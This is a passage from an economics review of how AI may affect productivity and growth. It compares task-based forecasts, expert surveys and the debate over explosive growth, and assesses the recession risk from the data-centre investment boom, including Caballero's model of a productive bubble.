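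Carlota Perez developed the best-known modern version in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She describes five revolutions and dates each from a single event: Arkwright's cotton mill (1771), the *Rocket* steam locomotive (1829), Carnegie's steelworks (1875), Ford's Model T (1908) and Intel's microprocessor (1971). In each, investors first pour money into the new technology and create a bubble. After a crash, the technology spreads widely and brings a "golden age" of growth if governments adapt.

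People now use this idea to predict that AI will raise growth. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, a December 2025 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, attributes the weak productivity growth since 2007 to the end of the wave that computers and the internet produced. It argues that 20 to 30 years of strong growth usually follow once a general-purpose technology becomes cheap and good enough. If AI is such a technology, it could raise American productivity growth from the 1.6% a year recorded since 2007 back towards the 2.3% of 1947 to 2007.

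The productivity record does not fit the long-wave theory well. The period from 1947 to 2007 includes the long slowdown after 1973, so it was not a single upswing. The revival that followed the spread of computers lasted about nine years, not 20 or 30. Someone who had used the theory in 2004 to predict two more decades of fast growth would have been wrong almost at once.

The waves are too irregular for their dates to predict the next one. The gaps between Perez's revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Adding the average gap of 50 years to 1971, when the latest revolution began, gives 2021, one year before ChatGPT's release. But adding the shortest and longest gaps gives 2004 and 2034, and nearly any new technology of the past two decades would fall within that range.

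The starting dates are also a matter of choice. Counting the computer age from the transistor in 1947, for example, would make the next wave start 24 years earlier, a shift of about half a wave. Perez has argued that AI is a later stage of the revolution that began in 1971 and not the start of a new one, so the same theory would give a different forecast.

Statistical tests cannot establish that long waves exist, because the data contain so few of them. A 50-year wave repeats only three times in 150 years, which is barely enough to distinguish it from a wave of 40 or 60 years. Detrending can also create the appearance of long waves. Kulish and Pagan simulated a random walk, which contains no cycle, and found that the extracted waves lasting 8 to 30 years were 2.3 times as large as those lasting 2 to 8 years. Any series with persistent shocks will have large, slow swings, so their size is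 not evidence of a long cycle, though economists often treat it as such. The same objection applies to Comin and Gertler's finding that swings lasting decades are larger than ordinary business cycles.

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues' model produces swings of 40 to 70 years. They suggest that these may correspond to Kondratiev waves, but note that researchers disagree about whether such waves exist. Technologies spread over decades and can raise productivity as they do, which gives some reason to expect an AI-led upswing. The waves add no information about when it would come or how large it would be.

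### When past relations break

In 1976, Lucas made a sharper version of Koopmans's objection. He pointed out that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relation that holds under one policy can disappear under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas was criticizing the large statistical models that governments then used to choose between policies.

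Suppose, with all figures in per cent, that

*unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)*

As long as the central bank keeps inflation near 2% on average, people expect 2%, and the data will fit the equation

*unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation*

Raising inflation to 5% may cut unemployment from 5% to 3.5% for a while, as an economist who knows only the second equation would predict. But once people expect 5% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, and the only lasting result is higher inflation. Many economists think something like this happened in the 1970s.

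A new technology can break relations in a similar way, even if policy stays the same. Unemployment usually falls when output grows faster than productivity and the labour force together. Suppose that this threshold is 2% a year and the past data fit

*change in unemployment = −0.5 × (output growth − 2)*

If AI raises productivity growth by one point, the threshold rises to 3%. Output growth of 3% would then leave unemployment unchanged, but the old equation would predict a fall of half a point a year. After four years, the unemployment forecast would be two points too low. A central bank that relied on it would expect a severe labor shortage and might raise interest rates unnecessarily.

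Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology. Most central banks now have models of this type. The remedy offers less protection against AI, because these models hold technology fixed or allow it to change only in familiar ways.

Some economists doubt that the Lucas critique matters much in practice. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons examined the research that cited it and found almost no solid evidence that changes in policy had broken particular equations. Small changes in policy may leave most economic relationships intact. The critique also provides no way to predict when a relationship will break or by how much, so it gives forecasters a reason to widen their ranges but no way to calculate the right width.

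### What each view would let a forecaster predict

Lucas's claim about co-movement and the main-shock results are most useful after a downturn has begun, and help little in predicting when the next recession will start. If unemployment starts to rise sharply, a forecaster can reasonably expect investment, output and hours to fall together. The forecaster doesn't need to know the cause, but the recession has to be an ordinary one. In early 2020, this approach would have given the wrong answer for services.

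A nine-year cycle would make the timing of recessions partly predictable. But even in the model of Beaudry and colleagues, shocks change the cycle's length so much that a forecaster could say only that the risk of recession was higher than usual. In their model, the same bad shock also reduces hours worked much more at the peak of a boom than at the bottom of a slump. A forecaster who accepts the model should therefore expect a financial shock to do more damage late in a boom, but could not say when the shock will come. This prediction deserves only a little weight, because the evidence for the cycle is weak and the risk of recession barely changes as expansions age.

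If Blanchard and Watson are right that shocks vary in type and size, a recession's depth is mostly unpredictable until the shock arrives. The size of the recovery is more predictable, because American unemployment has tended to fall about as much after a recession as it rose during it.

The business cycle is of little help in forecasting productivity over a decade on any of these views. The shock that Angeletos and colleagues find behind most recessions explains hardly any of the movement in TFP. Even a forecaster who could predict every recession would need other evidence to estimate how much AI will add to productivity.

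## Why do forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ so widely?

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on productivity by treating the economy as a large set of tasks and adding up what AI saves on each. Two 2024 papers did this with the same formula and got answers that differed by a factor of ten. Other estimates differ because they use different measures and periods, or because forecasters disagree about what very capable AI would do to an economy.

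### Adding up the savings

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If one industry becomes slightly more productive, TFP in the whole economy rises by that industry's gain multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. Even a major invention therefore adds little if it affects only a small industry. Suppose road haulage sales are 3% of GDP and hauliers learn to move the same goods with 10% less labour, fuel and equipment. That frees inputs worth 0.3% of GDP. In competitive markets those inputs are worth as much elsewhere, so the economy gains about 0.3%.

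Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, applied the theorem to tasks in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

*TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the cost*

The last term, labour's share of the cost, is needed because AI saves only on labour, which is only part of what a task costs. By Acemoglu's figures, $20 of every $100 of GDP comes from tasks that AI can affect, and using AI is profitable in 23% of those, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5% of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 66 cents. TFP therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years.

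Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8%. In their version, AI can affect $60 out of every $100, and using it is profitable for $30 of that. Labour accounts for $17.10 of the $30, and AI saves $6.84 of that labour cost. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes if only the input in that row changes to Aghion and Bunel's value.

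| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| All four | – | – | 10.3 | 6.8% |

The tenfold gap comes from multiplying differences in several inputs. The largest, in the share of tasks that AI can affect, accounts for a factor of three, and smaller differences in the same direction account for the rest. If each of the first three inputs could be half or double its best guess, the forecast could range from an eighth of the central estimate to eight times it.

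Acemoglu's inputs also depend on what AI could do and what it cost when they were measured. The 23% comes from a computer vision study that estimated the share of tasks a firm could profitably automate at the prices of the time. The 27% comes from two early studies of people working with language models. As AI gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating, and as it improves, the savings on each can grow. Using these figures for a ten-year forecast assumes that neither will change much.

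Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. When AI makes some tasks much cheaper and people can't easily substitute them for others, spending on those tasks shrinks, and so does the benefit of further savings. The resulting error is fairly small at the sizes economists are debating. Even in the most extreme of the Anthropic scenarios, simple multiplication gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, while the full model gives 13.4%. The formula's other omissions could be larger, because it counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products and whatever AI adds by doing research.

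### One effect in several units

Many published estimates measure different things, such as total factor productivity (TFP) or labour productivity. When TFP rises, firms usually add capital until the ratio of capital to output returns to its previous level. Labour productivity then rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, which is about 0.6. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year would therefore become about 1.1 points of labour productivity growth under the same assumptions about AI.

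*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several other estimates. In 2024, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In 2025, OECD economists estimated that it would add 0.4–1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries where AI can affect many jobs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Korinek and colleagues also cite a 2023 forecast by two Goldman Sachs economists that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth.

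| Estimate | Measure | Points a year | Converted to labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton, to 2035 | Productivity and GDP | about 0.15 | – |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity | about 1.5 | 1.5 |

After conversion, the OECD's two estimates nearly agree, and Aghion and Bunel's falls within the range of the later one. Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's estimates remain well below the others. Penn Wharton's gain of 1.5% by 2035 is closer to Acemoglu's estimate, though Korinek and colleagues class it with the larger ones. The gain is also mostly a level effect, since AI adds only about 0.05 points a year in the forty years after 2035.

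Estimates based on company investment show what AI would have to achieve for the spending to pay off, not what it is likely to achieve. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) suggests that productivity may have to nearly triple.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published their three scenarios in September 2026 as an Anthropic Institute working paper. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the technology's economic future. The scenarios have no probabilities attached. They use a version of the task formula with somewhat different definitions and start from a labour share of 60%.

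| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth by 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income in 2030 | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

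The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast because its first three inputs are almost the same as his, but it reaches them in six years instead of ten. In the substantial scenario, AI affects half as many tasks as Aghion and Bunel assume, but again over a shorter period. GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario, mainly because AI makes capital more profitable, so firms add more of it.

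Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so no one could tell from GDP figures up to then whether an economy was on the extreme path or the modest one.

The model leaves out business cycles, financial disruption and most effects of demand. In particular, it doesn't account for people who lose their jobs to AI cutting their spending, which would put others out of work. The average banking crisis has reduced output by about 10%, so a single crisis before 2030 could wipe out the whole gain in the substantial scenario. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could make the gain larger, and its treatment of research excludes AI improving itself.

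Anthropic had outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, comment on a draft, but did not ask them to endorse the results. It lists the criticisms it has not yet dealt with. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Several asked Anthropic to say more clearly that the scenarios exclude the extra demand from building data centres.

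### What do experts expect?

Karger and colleagues asked people for forecasts instead of building a model. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, researchers on AI policy, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The difference of half a percentage point or more reflects everything the respondents expected to affect growth, including AI.

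The economists expected modest growth even though they thought AI would probably keep improving. On average, they gave a 61.4% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and research projects that once took years take months or days. The survey counted a capability only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Even assuming this rapid progress, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. The experts as a whole forecast about 4%. They also expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

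Growth of 4% would be fast for a rich country, though the United States grew that quickly after the Second World War. Moll and Imas argue against double-digit growth, but even their baseline of 4–5% is higher than economists' median forecast for a world in which AI has already surpassed people at most tasks.

Forecasters can disagree about growth because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about how much that progress would affect the economy. Suppose that growth will be 2% unless AI progress is rapid. If one forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 10% and another at 50%, and both think it would bring 4% growth, their forecasts are 2.2% and 3.0%. If they agree on a 30% chance, but one thinks rapid progress would bring 3% growth and the other 10%, their forecasts are 2.3% and 4.4%. Karger and colleagues used a statistical version of this comparison to break down the experts'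 disagreement about the long run. Most of the disagreement was about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less was about how soon such AI will exist, so better evidence about AI's abilities would settle only a small part of it.

Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within groups than between them. This is surprising, because published forecasts seem to fall into two camps. The economist Tom Cunningham collected a large number of them and found that almost all economists forecast less than 3% a year, while AI insiders forecast far more, some as much as 30%. The most likely explanation for the difference is selection. Cunningham's list contains people who felt strongly enough to publish a forecast, whereas Karger and colleagues also heard from AI company employees who had never published one.

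In two studies, forecasters who disagreed about AI did not converge after considering each other's arguments. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 5% and the AI experts' was 25%. Participants then read each other's arguments, and could win prizes for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards, the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either.

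Asterisk attributes the disagreement to weak arguments. A growth model can produce explosive growth or business as usual, depending on assumptions that nobody can check, so reasonable people fall back on what they already believed. Karger and colleagues' survey fits this explanation fairly well, because its answers follow the pattern we would expect from people who agreed about the technology but had different ideas of how economies work.

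Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. The American public's median forecast in the Karger survey was growth of 2.5% a year. Anthropic's survey asked Americans about AI rather than growth, and the typical answers implied that GDP would be about 10% higher by 2030 than without AI, which would require roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year. Few people check whether their views of a technology and of the economy are consistent, and probably even fewer calculate what one implies for the other.

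### The dispute over double-digit growth

The highest forecasts would make the economy unrecognisable within a couple of decades. Moll and Imas cite forecasts of annual growth of 10–15% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30% or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has suggested planning for an economy that doubles, possibly every year, in the 2030s. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports a forecast of 7% from the investment firm ARK Invest, and contrasts such figures with the 0.1 percentage points a year that Acemoglu expects AI to add.

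Moll and Imas accept that such growth is possible in theory. In Solow's model, growth slows because each extra machine adds less output than the last, but this stops happening if machines can do the workers' jobs. They argue that five conditions must all hold for such growth to happen within 10 to 15 years.

Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. Jones also makes this weak-links argument, that the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest.

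Rapid growth would also require people to keep spending heavily on what AI produces. The economist Philip Trammell explains that a 1% rise in the output of one good raises real consumption by 1% multiplied by that good's share of spending. If goods made by AI account for 30% of spending and their output grows 40% a year, while everything else grows 1%, total growth is 12.7%. If those goods become so cheap that their share falls to 5%, total growth drops to about 3%, even though AI is improving as fast as before. On this account, technological progress could speed up enormously without much change in measured GDP growth.

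The third condition is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest enough to produce it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses an argument by Martin Ford, a writer on automation, that an economy of mass production must decline once machines take most jobs, because workers are also its customers. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) makes a related criticism of forecasts in general, that forecasters study how much more AI could help to produce but seldom ask what people would want it for.

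Ford's argument holds only in part in Anthropic's extreme scenario. GDP is 32% higher than without AI, but labour's share of it is 45% instead of 60%, so workers as a group earn and can buy almost exactly as much as they would have without AI. All of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by about 80%. The growth can happen only if they spend or invest that extra income.

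Moll and Imas's remaining conditions are that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value, and that it makes technology advance explosively by taking over research. Jones points out that weak links make cyber incidents more worrying. Weak links slow down the benefits of AI, but a criminal who uses AI to break one link, such as the payment system, could do great damage to the whole chain.

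People who expect explosive growth have a good reply to the claim that all five conditions must hold. *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the condition about research by assuming that machines do all the work but technology improves in no other way. The limit on growth is then how fast factories, power plants and robots can produce more of themselves. American statistics on what each industry buys from the others make it possible to calculate that speed. If production concentrated on the industries that matter most for copying the economy's equipment, the economy could double in about a year.

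This is a maximum, and it requires enormous investment. Suppose machines do all the work, capital is worth three times a year's output and 5% of it wears out each year. Then

*growth = (share of output invested ÷ 3) − 5%*

| Share of output invested | Growth per year | Growth per year if each machine produced twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
| 100% | 28.3% | 61.7% |

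Even with complete automation, investing a fifth of output, roughly the current US share, would give growth of under 2%. Double-digit growth would require either much more investment or much better machines. The example supports the optimists' claim that explosive research isn't strictly necessary, but it makes Moll and Imas's condition about investment much harder to meet.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reply to the condition about economy-wide automation. In a model from Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks. A short burst of such growth is possible even with weak links. If AI becomes infinitely productive at 30% of tasks, the people and machines that used to do them move to the other 70%, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, then output ends up about 66% higher. If that took two and a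 half years, growth would average about 22% a year and then fall back. Most of the disagreement is about whether so much automation could happen that quickly.

Both sides appeal to history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Tamay Besiroglu argues that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again with industrialization, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Catch-up growth shows that a country can build factories, roads and houses that quickly, but the richest countries can't grow by copying richer ones.

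Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet on AI-driven growth that Moll made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and one partner staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not win the bet.

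At odds of four to one, a person betting on fast growth should think its probability is above 20%, and a person betting against it should think it is below 20%, so the odds don't give either side's estimate. The bet also leaves most of the dispute open. If growth averaged 10% a year, Moll would win the bet even though he had been wrong in the wider dispute. He would lose it if output jumped by 15% once and then grew normally, although the optimists' forecast of lasting fast growth would have failed.

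### How the forecasts have done so far

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has forecast its progress since early 2025, scored his own and other people's predictions in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that nearly everyone expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

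| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

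The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

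None of these questions is about productivity. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but this was easy to predict because effects so far are small in every scenario, from Acemoglu's to the most extreme. Fast-growing revenue doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion, some of it from abroad, equals about 0.3% of American GDP.

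The figure for work tasks is the closest to an input of the productivity formula. The share of all work done with AI is the share of tasks that AI can affect multiplied by the share of those tasks for which it is actually used. This comes to 4.6% after ten years for Acemoglu, 4% for the modest scenario, 12% for the substantial scenario, and 30% for both the extreme scenario and Aghion and Bunel. Todd reports 5.7% for the end of 2025, which is already above the two lowest figures, and expects 12% by 2027, three years before the substantial scenario would reach it.

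The comparison is rough, because a task counts as done with AI's help even if the help was slight. Someone who asks a chatbot to check one paragraph of a report does not save 27% of the cost of writing it. If the average saving on assisted tasks were only 5%, then 5.7% of tasks would yield a TFP gain of about 0.15%, less than a quarter of Acemoglu's estimate. So the evidence suggests that Acemoglu's figure for adoption was too low, but his figure for productivity may not have been, because it also depends on how much each use of AI saves, which is harder to measure than how often people use it.

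## Could the AI investment boom itself cause a slump?

AI has so far added little to productivity, but building data centres already takes up a large share of American investment. A sudden stop in that spending could reduce output even if the technology later turned out to be as useful as its builders hope. How far output would fall depends largely on how much of the spending goes to American producers and on who would bear the losses.

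### The size of the boom

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's owner, Alphabet, do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles these five firms' capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending, five firms | Relative to US GDP | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | – |
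| 2023 | $150 billion | 0.5% | −$5 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | +$76 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | +$155 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | +$374 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | +$335 billion |

Investment plans have grown since Wachter and Wachter made these estimates in June. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the 2026 total at more than $800 billion. In December, Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reported plans for $500 billion more than the 2026 level.

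The totals cover the whole world and include some warehouses and offices, so the percentages are rough. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, measured American spending on data centres and their equipment and got a similar figure, about $840 billion a year or 2.5% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, and computing equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus.

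### Why estimates of its contribution to growth conflict

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculated in 2025 that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of that year, according to Reportify's *Most US Growth Now Rides on AI*. In November 2026 he estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total since mid-2024.

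The earlier figure counted all of the spending without subtracting imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that goes on foreign chips and servers, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $75, and GDP rises by $25. The same contribution is also a larger share of growth when growth is weak, as it was in early 2025.

For the later estimate, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The model also accounts for the central bank's response. The economy was already near full employment and inflation was too high, so the extra data-centre spending raised interest rates and discouraged other building. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22% and office construction by 13%.

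The boom also raises spending through the stock market. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this spending raises Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. Societe Generale's *2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure for 2025 alone, with about half a percentage point from investment after subtracting imports and another half from wealth. The response of interest rates, which a simple count of spending leaves out, probably explains part of the gap.

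Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the five firms spend a record $1,090 billion in 2027, both the increase and the direct boost to growth will be slightly smaller than in 2026. If they spent the same amount in 2028, the boost would disappear. The smaller boost in 2027 is partly why American banks expect growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese summary of their year-end forecasts.

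### What a reversal would cost

In the Federal Reserve's model, a bust lowers growth by about as much as a boom raises it. If the buildout ended and the AI-related gains in share prices vanished, growth would be about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Subtracting half a point from the banks' forecasts leaves growth of 1.4% to 2.0%, which is far from a recession. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects AI investment to fall in 2028 and the main American share index to end 2027 at 17% below its October 2026 peak (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). But it thinks a recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services holds up, and that Taiwan and South Korea are more exposed (EconoTimes, 2026, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*). Those countries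 make much of the equipment that America imports, so they would lose the orders.

The model may understate the damage. Furman warns in *What If?* that it handles the financial system poorly and that economists estimated many of its relationships using data from calm periods, so it tends to produce small responses. A larger fall in share prices could do more damage. By a common rule of thumb, American households cut their annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A loss of $10 trillion would then cut spending by about $300 billion, or 1% of GDP, before any response from the central bank.

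The greatest uncertainty is about debt. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that in 2026 the five firms' capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations for the first time. The firms increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and loans from private funds, often through separate companies whose borrowing does not appear on the firms' balance sheets. Repayment of much of this debt depends on rent from a handful of tenants and on the future value of chips that may soon be out of date. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the losses would reach lenders who may not know how much risk they share. The average banking crisis has lowered output by about 10%, so the size of a slump would depend far more on who holds the debt than on the direct loss of construction work.

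Forecasters disagree about the risk of a slump. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan expects a harmless slowdown in AI spending in 2027, whereas Bank of America warns that a collapse would drag down shares, consumer spending and jobs together. *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Oxford Economics thinks the expansion is in its late stages and the next recession could be deep and painful. The debt that builds up during an expansion is a better reason to worry than the expansion's age, which is weak evidence by itself.

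### Five firms and the law of averages

Economists once assumed that the fortunes of individual companies hardly matter to the whole economy, because one firm's bad year offsets another's good one. If *N* firms of equal size have independent ups and downs of typical size *s*, the typical movement in their total is

*s ÷ √N*

With a million firms and *s* at 12%, that is about 0.01%. In a 2011 paper, the economist Xavier Gabaix showed that this reasoning fails when a few firms are very large. The general formula is

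*s × √(sum of the squares of each firm's share)*

and a few large shares dominate the sum. Gabaix estimated that events specific to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the ups and downs in the country's output growth.

AI investment is an extreme case. If each of the five firms' spending in 2026 could independently turn out 30% above or below plan, their total would typically miss by about $106 billion, or 0.34% of American GDP. If the same budget were split equally among a thousand firms, the typical miss would be 0.02% of GDP. If all five firms cut spending by 30% together, it would fall by about $227 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, though lower imports would offset perhaps three-quarters of the effect on GDP.

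The five firms are more likely to cut investment together than separately, because they are betting on the same technology and share many customers and suppliers. Econbrowser cites an estimate that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, accounts for about $700 billion of corporate commitments, some of them to its own customers. Gabaix's formula assumes that shocks to firms are independent, so it understates the risk when one disappointing year for AI could change all five firms' plans.

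### A bubble that leaves something behind

A boom can rest on exaggerated hopes and still make the country richer. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) builds a model in which this happens only if the hopes last long enough. The model starts from the link between share prices and investment. When the stock market values a company's equipment at more than it costs to buy, the company buys more.

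The return on capital normally falls as firms add more equipment. But AI capital does some of the workers' tasks, which adds to the labour available to work with other machines. Over a wide range, this stops the return from falling. It falls again only once the economy has installed as much AI as its power supply, data and organisations can absorb.

Much of the income from AI goes to the owners of capital, who save more as they become richer. They will then hold capital for a lower return:

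*required return = ρ ÷ (1 + θ × wealth)*

Here ρ is the return that owners of capital would require if they had almost no wealth, and θ measures how strongly wealth makes them save. The economy is in a steady state when capital earns exactly the return its owners require.

An invented example shows why there can be more than one such state. Suppose ρ is 8%, θ is 0.01, 5% of capital wears out each year, and capital earns 4% after wear while the stock is between 50 and 150 units.

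| Capital installed | Return it earns | Return owners require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 5.8% | 5.8% | Poorer steady state |
| 75 | 4.0% | 4.6% | Capital shrinks |
| 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | Threshold |
| 125 | 4.0% | 3.6% | Capital grows |
| 222 | 2.5% | 2.5% | Richer steady state |

In the richer state, output is about 2.2 times as high as in the poorer one. Wages are about 35% higher, although workers' share of income falls from 67% to 40%. But investors who judge returns correctly will never take the economy there from a capital stock of 38, because capital earns less than they require when the stock is between 50 and 100.

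Optimism can carry the economy across the gap. In this example, investors must overestimate the return by at least 2 percentage points while capital is below 50. The necessary error falls to 1 point when capital reaches 75, and to zero at 100. Caballero assumes that the extra return does not exist, so investors gradually learn that they were wrong:

*belief after t years = starting belief ÷ (1 + h × t)*

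where *h* is the speed of learning. The table starts with an error of 3 points and shows how much capital must be in place by each date to keep the boom alive.

| Years | Belief if learning is slow (*h* = 0.05) | Capital needed | Belief if learning is fast (*h* = 0.2) | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | no minimum | 1.5 points | 62.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 50 | 1.0 point | 75 |
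| 20 | 1.5 points | 62.5 | 0.6 points | 85 |

Capital has to grow by about 3% a year for the first ten years if learning is slow, and by more than 10% a year for the first five if learning is fast. If capital passes 100 before the belief fades, share prices still fall, but the capital remains and the economy continues to the richer state on its own. If the belief fades sooner, share prices drop at once and capital slowly shrinks back to 38. The outcomes differ only because of timing, since the technology is the same in both cases. In models where a change of mood alone can switch the economy between fast and slow growth, the mood does not have to last long enough for anyone to build anything.

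No one could observe the threshold in advance. Caballero's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated where the American economy would fall in his model. The richer steady state exists only if wealth makes owners save much more. If wealth has no such effect (θ = 0), the model has a single steady state and a bubble leaves no permanent gain.

The model also understates the harm of a failed boom. Wages never drop below their starting level, because everyone always has a job and no bank can fail. In a real bust, building workers and suppliers would lose work, and defaults could spread. The model gives good support to the idea that a bubble can do lasting good, but it cannot measure the damage from one that bursts early. Interest rates do not help identify which path the economy is on, because in the model they rise during any AI boom, and American rates are rising now partly because of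 inflation.

### Reading future productivity from investment

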